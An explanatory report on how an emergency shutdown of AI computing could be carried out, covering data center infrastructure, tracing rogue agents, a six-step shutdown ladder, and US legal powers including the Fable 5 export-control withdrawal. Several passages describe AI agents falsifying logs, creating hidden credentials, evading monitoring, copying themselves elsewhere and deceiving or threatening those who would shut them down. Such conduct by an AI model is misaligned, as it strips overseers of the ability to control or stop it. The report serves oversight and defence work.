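# Emergency shutdown of AI computing: how it could be done and what it would cost

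## What an emergency shutdown is and what it would switch off

An emergency shutdown of AI computing deliberately stops the computers an AI system runs on, within minutes to days, to halt harm in progress. The idea comes from industrial safety. Refineries and chemical plants have systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) applies this idea to AI.

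Suppose an AI system is doing damage, perhaps by breaking into computer networks, and a person with authority over it decides that it must stop today. That person needs to know which machines to turn off, how to turn them off, and what else will go off with them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that month, and the office of one of them, Ted Lieu, gave the break-in as one reason for the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But their draft is dated three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging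 Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that powerful AI systems have no single off switch because they run across many computers at once. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that for AI such a switch is more an aspiration than a reality. AI systems depend on buildings, power lines, cables and control programs, each of which someone can shut off separately.

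### What the term leaves out

An emergency shutdown differs from a negotiated halt of AI development, in which companies or governments agree to stop training more capable models for months or years. The parties to a halt need to check that everyone complies, but they can leave existing models in service. An emergency shutdown may have to switch off a model already in service, and it cannot wait for rivals to agree. The two ideas still come up together. Hall describes the kill switch as a last resort that people kept raising in September 2026, as calls to slow the most advanced AI grew louder.

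Routine power curtailment also shuts computers down, at least partly. Electricity companies sometimes ask large customers to use less power when supply is tight. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, cites a proposal under which data centers would give up 0.25% of their yearly consumption by partly shutting down at peak times. That equals about 22 hours of full shutdown a year, and it could free almost enough grid capacity for all the US data centers expected in 2030. But the operator chooses which jobs to slow, and may be able to meet the request by starting its own generators and computing as before. Curtailment can therefore relieve the grid without stopping a particular AI system.

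### Inside an AI data center

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits. It counts neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and contain hardware specialized for AI. The buildings are usually less than 10 km apart. A "site" can therefore be a campus with several halls and more than one tenant.

An AI data centre is built around AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The chips sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and the servers are mounted in fridge-sized racks. Packed this closely, the chips produce intense heat. In modern sites, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates in the racks and passes the heat to a stream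 of water, which releases it outdoors. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of a site's electricity reaches the chips, and cooling uses a significant share of the rest.

Data centers normally draw electricity from the grid through a substation. If that supply fails, backup power comes immediately from batteries and then from diesel generators. The generators can often carry the whole site at its peak, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that backup capacity is sometimes much smaller, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Some data centers also routinely generate their own power on site, typically with gas turbines, and need little or none from the grid.

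Fiber-optic cables connect the site to the internet and to the owner's other sites. They carry users' requests, the answers, and the commands engineers elsewhere use to manage the machines. If one site cannot supply enough power for a very large job, a company can connect several sites by fiber and split the job among them.

### Training and serving

A workload is a job running on these computers. The two main kinds of AI workload are training and serving. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting it using vast amounts of data. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model to answer requests. It includes both public products and a developer's private use of its own models, for tests or for its staff.

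Ostrovsky puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10²⁶ calculations and a single reply at around 10¹⁴, so one training run takes about as much computation as a trillion replies. To finish in reasonable time, a company spreads training over hundreds of thousands of chips that work in step. This coordination shows in a site's power use. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that the chips can power up and down together within milliseconds, and that half the load of a very large site can come and go every few seconds.

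For a shutdown, the most important technical fact about AI workloads is that training is easier to interrupt than the use of a finished model. The chips in a training run depend on one another, so interrupting some of them generally stalls the whole run. A copy of a finished model needs far fewer chips, and a company can run many copies in several data centers at once, so turning off one leaves the others running.

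An outsider also cannot assume that a company's machines are mostly serving users or mostly training new models. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and research includes many experiments besides the training run for the next product.

### Megawatts, homes and chips

Data centers are usually measured by electric power, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). An average US household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt is enough for about 830 homes and one gigawatt for about 830,000. An energy executive Malik interviewed compared a gigawatt site to a city the size of Boston.

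Two versions of the figure are in circulation. IT power covers the computing hardware alone; total facility power adds cooling and other overheads, and is 20 to 50% higher. To get from IT power to a number of chips, Epoch AI divides by the rated power of one chip and by an allowance for the rest of the server and network, typically 1.74:

chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × 1.74)

With chips rated at one kilowatt each, a megawatt of IT power runs about 575 of them.

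Chips differ in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match their peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.9 GW, which is enough power for about 1.5 million homes.

### How much there is, and where

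The newest figures from Epoch AI cover 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of IT power between them, or 20.4 GW in all. New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. On average the sites draw 60 to 80% of their capacity. The five largest are these:

| Site | Owner | Known users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
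| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These five account for 28% of the IT power at all 99 sites. The figures are estimates, and a site's true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the published figure about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). They also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

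The amount of AI computing outside the list is less certain. The 99 sites hold an estimated 46% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. If the rest uses the same amount of electricity per unit of computing power, the world total is around 44 GW, with a range of 26 to 68 GW. Epoch AI separately calculated that all the AI chips sold by the main manufacturers through 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State, and sales have continued since. Much of the unlisted computing is probably in data centers below 100 MW, which are harder to find.

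In May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known GPU clusters and China held 15%, by Epoch AI's count. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some large sites are in countries that own few chips themselves, such as Malaysia, because American cloud companies often build abroad and Chinese firms can rent computing offshore.

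Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. So in theory, these five companies could turn off most of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced models, rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a given building is often secret. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers, including the labs inside Google and Meta, together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, and systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram. An order to stop every AI chip would therefore mostly shut down machines that have nothing to do with the most advanced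 models.

### Three scales and four measures

The smallest shutdown would cover one workload or one site, such as a single model, a training run, or the whole of Colossus 2. A regional shutdown would cover data centers that share a stretch of grid or a network, such as those of northern Virginia, and the largest would cover the world. Difficulty does not rise evenly with scale. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". He also thought that local action could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. Most of the practical uncertainty is about shutdowns between these extremes, where one order has to reach dozens of sites and several owners.

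Four quantities can be used to compare shutdown methods at any of these scales. One is time to effect, which is the time between the shutdown order and the moment the target workload stops. It excludes the time people spend noticing the problem and debating the order, which may take hours or days and can easily be longer than the shutdown itself.

The share of the target stopped is the fraction of the dangerous workload that ceases, and it depends on what is counted. Suppose a model is running in ten data centers of equal size and an order closes nine. The shutdown has stopped 90% of the computing power, but the harm continues if it needs only one copy of the model. If the ten data centers were instead being used for a training run, closing nine could be enough to stop it.

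A shutdown would also stop any other services that relied on the same chips, building, power line or cable. In a colocation data center, whose owner rents space and power to many firms, cutting the power to one tenant may also take down a bank or a hospital system. Feldgoise and colleagues write that broader interventions tend to cause more collateral damage, and that different incidents call for different interventions. Blocking an account may stop a criminal who misuses a commercial model, while an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control may require several broad measures together.

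Time to recover is the time from the decision to restart until normal operation returns. It needs to be measured separately for the AI workloads and for everything else that went down with them, because a method that does not damage the chips may still leave a city waiting for power to be restored.

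## Finding the machines and choosing where to intervene

The first people to notice an AI incident may be its victims, who can see the damage but not which computers caused it. For example, Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, a model connected to software tools that let it act without a person directing each step. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had told law enforcement about the break-in without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

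OpenAI had taken most of that time to find out that its own models were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the day of the announcement without realizing this. By July 19 it was investigating a break-in on its internal systems and revoking the credentials involved (passwords and digital keys for accounts). The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. If the attack had still been under way, those four days would have passed before anyone knew which machines to stop.

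### Tracing an agent to an account

Each company held half of the evidence, which *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes as a general problem. The victim has a record of the agent's actions and the network traffic they produced, but cannot see which customer account the agent was using. The company that hosts the model logs the text, time and customer account of every request, but cannot see what the agent does with the answers.

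The researchers propose a way to trace an agent to the account it uses to access its model. An investigator plants distinctive text where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference code in a customer support message. The agent passes the code to its model in its next request. The investigator then gives the code and a narrow time window to the companies that host models, and they search their logs for the matching account. An operator who wants to stay hidden could filter out odd codes, so the researchers also developed signals from information the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call. In their tests, the codes worked almost perfectly on agents whose operators were not trying to evade the search, and the subtler signals remained detectable despite attempts to disguise them.

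If the search succeeds, the host can suspend the account. The agent then loses its model wherever the chips are, so responders may not need to find a building. But the method requires a host that keeps logs and cooperates, and an investigator who can put text in front of the agent. It does not work for a model that runs entirely on its operator's own machines, because no outside company logs the requests. Responders then have to find the hardware.

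### From an account to a rack

The model's developer and its cloud provider hold the most direct records of where a model is running. The developer's scheduling software tracks which servers run each copy, and the cloud provider can match those servers to a building and a rack. These records don't include copies that someone has moved elsewhere, and they can't be trusted if a capable agent has broken into the computers that hold them.

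Cloud providers' billing records also show who pays, what kind of machines the customer rents and in which region. But the named account holder may be a reseller, or someone whose login a thief is using. An agent may also rent extra machines through a legitimate customer's account, so the bill goes to a firm that doesn't know about them. An unexplained rise in that bill can be a clue. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recommends watching for billing anomalies and unusual purchases of computing power as a supplement to network monitoring.

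Network addresses are often the first lead, because the victim's logs contain them. Internet providers and hosting companies can identify which customer was using an address at a given time. But the address in the logs usually belongs to the machine that runs the agent's tools, or to a relay in front of it, and the model may be running in another company's data center. To find that data center, investigators have to follow the agent's connection to its model, which may pass through several intermediaries. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests software for finding unauthorized agents on company computers, catalogs 184 hosts and address ranges that agents contact. They include resellers that offer many developers' models through one service, and relays that pass requests on to a developer under a different web address. Eight of the entries, including Hugging Face's website, also carry traffic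 unrelated to AI.

In a colocation data center, the owner's leases and floor plans show which racks each tenant occupies and which electrical circuits feed them. These records are the most direct way to find a switch to turn off. But the owner generally does not know what a tenant's machines are doing, and the tenant may have rented them to someone else.

Chip makers and distributors know who bought their chips and where they shipped them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to tracking these shipments or sending inspectors to check a data center's chips against a list. They consider chips that report their own location much less ready. Shipping records go out of date when a buyer resells, moves or smuggles the chips, and even a perfect list would not show which chips are running a particular model.

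Electricity companies know each site's service address, account holder and consumption over time, which can help confirm that a suspected building is a large data center. But the account may be in a landlord's name, a single meter may cover dozens of tenants, and a site that generates its own power may barely appear in the utility's records. The European Union also requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy performance every year, but not what they compute.

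None of these records is enough alone. A network address might lead to a cloud account, the account to a firm, and the firm's lease to a row of racks. Each record is held by a different organization, which may want a legal demand before it hands over customer data. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already trace individual incidents this way, but they worry that every case needs a separate investigation across several organizations, while agents can produce new incidents faster than people can investigate them.

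### Why a model in service is harder to find

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most detailed study of shutdown by power cut. It points out that because running an AI system takes fewer chips than training it, a dangerous system could run at many more places than could have trained it, and those places are smaller and harder to spot.

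By a rough calculation, a training run on 200,000 chips rated at one kilowatt each needs about 348 MW of IT power, including the rest of the server and network. Few sites in the world are that large, and they show up in satellite images. If one copy of the finished model fits in a single rack of 72 such chips, running it takes about 125 kW, as much as 100 or so American homes. A 100 MW data center could hold 800 of these racks, and a site too small for the European reporting rule could still run three.

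Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, are more hopeful about detection. They argue that the most capable agents depend on models hosted by a few cloud providers, and that traffic to those providers is the most reliable place to look for an agent out of control. They rate monitoring this traffic as moderately feasible and highly valuable. They rate spotting an agent that is copying itself across data centers as barely feasible for outsiders but highly feasible for a regulator with access to companies' records. They had no confirmed loss-of-control incident to test these ratings against.

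The two papers are compatible because a few companies can own many buildings. While an agent relies on a hosted model, responders can start with the host and may never need a map. They lose that advantage once the agent has its own copy of a model on private machines. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can detect less as a system moves from the cloud to its operator's own hardware. Barnett and colleagues consider the worst case, in which many copies run on home computers or hijacked machines, and judge that finding them all could be effectively impossible.

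### The six-step ladder

Once authorities have found the machines, they still have to decide how to stop them. Colgan and colleagues list the options in order, with the least precise and most costly last. The list is meant for loss of control, in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system. They exclude deliberate misuse and ordinary malfunctions because in those cases authorities can give orders to an owner.

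| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Voluntary network disconnection and revocation of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| Model-level shutdown | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
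| Facility-level shutdown | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

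The deployer in the first row is the firm that puts a model to use, which may not be the firm that built it. Colgan and colleagues see early signs of trouble in the first two steps. In tests, AI agents may have been able to get around monitoring, and they have obtained and used credentials that their operators did not know about.

According to the paper, a grid disconnection matters only if the earlier steps fail, which could happen for four reasons. The developer may refuse to act because of the commercial or legal consequences, or may be unable to. The system may have taken over the credentials and monitoring tools that people would use against it. Or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control.

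A capable AI system could cause all four of these events by deceiving its developer, falsifying the monitoring data, and persuading or threatening the people who would give the order. Colgan and colleagues conclude that an adversarial system would try to do exactly this. If the events were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of occurring, all four would coincide only once in 10,000 cases, but it would be a mistake to assume that independence. A plan in which every step relies on the same staff and the same computer network therefore offers less protection than the number of steps suggests.

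The ladder is a less reliable guide to side effects. It places a developer's withdrawal of a model before a colocation operator's shutdown of racks. Yet withdrawing a popular model everywhere could disrupt millions of users, while switching off four racks might affect one firm. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), account for this by separating an intervention's level from its breadth. Their levels range from chips and buildings to networks and software, and each offers both narrow and broad actions. At the network level, a responder could block one address or cut the connections among many. At the level of physical infrastructure, a responder could target anything from a single chip to a whole data center.

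### An agent on rented racks

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a hypothetical case. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm. The model is closed, meaning its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are not public. The firm fine-tunes it, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation data center.

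Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm falsified, normal-looking logs. Revoking credentials fails because the agent has created more under the firm's verified billing relationship, and nobody has a complete list. Model-level shutdown fails because the license governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware.

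In this case, the developer's request logs would contain no trace of the agent, since its requests never reach the developer. Billing records would point to a legitimate customer, and the utility's meter might cover the entire building. The developer's list of licensees and the colocation operator's lease would be more useful, because together they could connect the model to the firm and the firm to particular racks.

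From there, a narrow shutdown is physically simple. The colocation operator could switch off the circuits to those racks, or unplug their network cables, and leave the other tenants running. Persuading the operator is harder, because its tenant pays the rent and can produce logs that show normal activity, and the operator may fear a lawsuit if the accusation turns out to be false. A court could order it to act, but that takes time. The utility would probably have to disconnect the whole building, and even then the building's generators could keep the agent running.

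### When a power cut is worth considering

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most wanted in incidents like this one, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and no developer can stop it through software. A less capable system would probably not get past the earlier steps. In a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal and organizational obstacles the paper is about. And a system that can move to almost any device would just move elsewhere, which Colgan and colleagues say some agents already seem able to do.

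Their condition for a useful power cut amounts to a race:

time to detect + time to locate + time to obtain an order + time to effect < time the system needs to re-establish itself elsewhere

Only the fourth term depends on the switch. Even an instant power cut would fail in the Hugging Face case if the agent could set itself up on other machines in less than four days. A court-ordered disconnection could also take long enough for an agent to copy itself, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). A power cut makes most sense in the middle range, but Colgan and colleagues still call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best.

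### Matching the incident to an intervention

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone preparing a shutdown order ask where the incident originates and which intervention, or combination of interventions, would stop it with the least disruption. The next step is to identify who has technical control over that intervention and how to reach them. Feldgoise and colleagues call this party the intervention owner, and it may not be the developer or owner of the technology. The last step is to decide how to verify that the intervention worked.

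These questions leave out time, and the ladder leaves out the search for the machines. Combined, they give a workable procedure:

1. **Define the target.** Decide which workload has to stop and how much of it. For a training run, part of the hardware may be enough. For a model in service, assume that every copy matters.
2. **Look for an account first.** Ask the companies that host models to search their logs, and trace the network addresses at the same time. If a host finds the account, it should suspend it and keep the records.
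3. **If there is no account, look for the hardware.** Work from licenses, cloud bills and colocation leases to specific racks. Confirm the location with records from at least two organizations, one of them outside the suspected system's reach.
4. **List everyone who can stop those machines.** Note for each one how to reach them, how fast they can act and what else would go down. Choose the narrowest action that would stop every known copy in time.
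5. **Ask for voluntary action and prepare a compulsory order in parallel.** Set the deadline by how quickly the system could move, and go straight to a broader action if the narrow one would take too long.
6. **Check the result from outside.** Use the victims' network logs and power readings at the racks, not the system's own reports. If the harm continues, a copy or a connection is missing from the list, and the search has to resume while the known machines stay off.

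## Who can order a shutdown and how long an order takes

Colgan and colleagues conclude that no federal or state official in the United States has a quick, lawful way to cut the power to a runaway AI system. They see the courts as the realistic route if private firms refuse to act. On June 12, 2026, however, the federal government used export law, without cutting any power, to get a developer to take two of the world's leading models offline in less than five hours. The order worked so quickly because the developer still controlled the models and chose to obey.

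To order a shutdown, officials might use existing powers from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. These powers differ in what has to go wrong before officials can use them, whom an order binds and how fast it takes effect.

### Courts

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows that irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The order can come within hours of the request. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, it normally lasts up to 14 days and binds the defendant and anyone working with the defendant who knows about it.

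Courts have authorized the removal of particular machines from other people's data centers. In 2011 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. With a court order and an escort of US marshals, its staff seized servers from hosting companies in seven American cities. The seizure came about five weeks after Microsoft filed the suit, even though the company already knew where the servers were.

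A judge also needs a legal wrong to act on. Victims of hacking can sue under federal computer crime law, and police can seize servers with a search warrant. But an AI system's escape from human control does not by itself violate a law, so a request for a shutdown order before any damage occurs would be harder to justify.

### Electricity and communications emergencies

Energy law allows faster orders, but mostly for keeping the power on. In an emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order companies, without notice or a hearing, to connect facilities and to generate, deliver or transmit electricity. The department has used this power to issue orders on data centers' backup generators. Using it to cut off one customer because of what its computers are doing would require a very broad reading of the text.

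In 2015 Congress let the president declare grid security emergencies, for example over a cyberattack that threatens the grid. The Secretary of Energy can then order protective measures for up to 15 days at a time. This power might cover an AI agent that was attacking power stations, but probably not one that was stealing from hospitals. No president declared such an emergency in the law's first ten years. Texas has a more direct power over large new customers. Its grid operator can have them disconnected, but only when electricity runs short.

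The closest federal power over network connections is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It allows the president to close facilities for communication by wire or cable after proclaiming a state or threat of war. For radio, any national emergency is enough, but data centers communicate through fiber-optic cable. No president has used the section to shut down part of the internet.

### Export controls

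The Commerce Department can impose export controls without a war or a power shortage. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can write privately to a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. These "is informed" letters bind the company at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In June 2026 it sent one about access to AI models.

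### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released both models, which were versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to get past Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

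The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The two sides disagree about how much warning the company had. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, and that the government had never before indicated that it considered the export of Fable a security threat. Fortune (2026) reports that senior White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and had used export controls as a last resort.

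Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m., so the order took effect within 4 hours and 39 minutes. The whole process took little more than a day from Jassy's call on June 11.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a license before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's other models stayed in service. Some of the people who lost access were defending computer networks, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights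 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back the cyber capabilities of US allies.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend to negotiate the models' return, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. Negotiating the return took 18 days, and switching the main service back on took about one more. A withdrawal like this damages no equipment, so the time to recover depends mainly on how soon the two sides agree.

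To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for future models. DW reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

The shutdown may not have averted much danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak exposed several software flaws and produced a demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones that stayed on the market during the shutdown. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

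The case is a limited precedent for an emergency shutdown because export law governs only who may receive a technology. The letter did not require Anthropic to turn off any chips, delete the models or stop its American staff from running them. A ban on foreign users would not have stopped the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face the following month, because they were running in an internal test.

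### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows the Commerce Department to require a license when exports might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a license requirement that covers every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

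The main legal dispute is over whether someone who sends a question to a model and receives an answer has received an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users never receive its weights or code, and in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 the department treated remote use of software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

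The department could reply that access may give away some of the technology itself, because foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copycat. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also laboriously work back from the machine-readable version of a program to its original code, yet the regulations do not treat that version as released technology. Rozenshtein raises another possible reply, that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them.

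Sanctions law would have been weaker still. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act protects the exchange of "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury's sanctions office has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

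No court has ruled on whether such an order is legal. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". For now, an agency can do this in practice, at least when the company would rather comply than risk criminal penalties. The same letter would have no effect on a hijacker or on an AI system that nobody controls.

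Officials can also ask a company to restrict access to a model instead of ordering it to. Several weeks before the June order, according to a source close to Anthropic, the government asked the company to end one global telecommunications firm's access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so. On June 26, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. A request needs no legal basis and can be much narrower than an order, but the company can refuse it.

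### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power designed for the purpose. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9917. The text that Lieu published, dated July 13, has these main terms:

| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which AI systems does it cover? | Those whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
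| Which companies? | Those that run such a system, offer it to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| What allows an order? | The system resists a lawful shutdown, hides something from its monitors, escapes control, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Structured testing does not count |
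| Who decides? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What can the order require? | Action in proportion to the incident, from suspending one account to shutting down the system |
| How can the company appeal? | It can petition the secretary within 48 hours and a federal appeals court within 60 days |
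| What if it disobeys? | A fine of up to $20 million a day |

The secretary would have five days to answer a petition, and an unanswered petition would count as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a company could wait a week for its first answer with its product offline.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would issue rules requiring companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, end users' access and suspend individual accounts. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practical and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance, for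 example by inspecting the site.

The bill sets no deadline in hours for the shutdown itself. The secretary must also find that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning would not be enough. Resisting a shutdown counts as an incident even if no one has been hurt, so this requirement is less limiting than it may seem.

The bill would not have authorized the June order against Anthropic, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak during testing and nobody had reported any deaths or major damage. But the bill would leave export law as it is, so a future administration could still use export law whenever the bill's requirements seemed too demanding.

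The Senate has its own bill on the issue, S. 5417, and California addressed it in an executive order issued on September 18, 2026. In the United Kingdom, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concerns shutting down data centers themselves.

### Who might misuse an off switch

Many of the critics' worries about political abuse come from the June case. Anthropic and the administration had already been fighting for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while the company wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American business. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated, and the government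 reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who had often clashed with Anthropic, denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. He said that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could turn Fable into a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Both accounts could be partly true, but outsiders could not judge between them because the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria.

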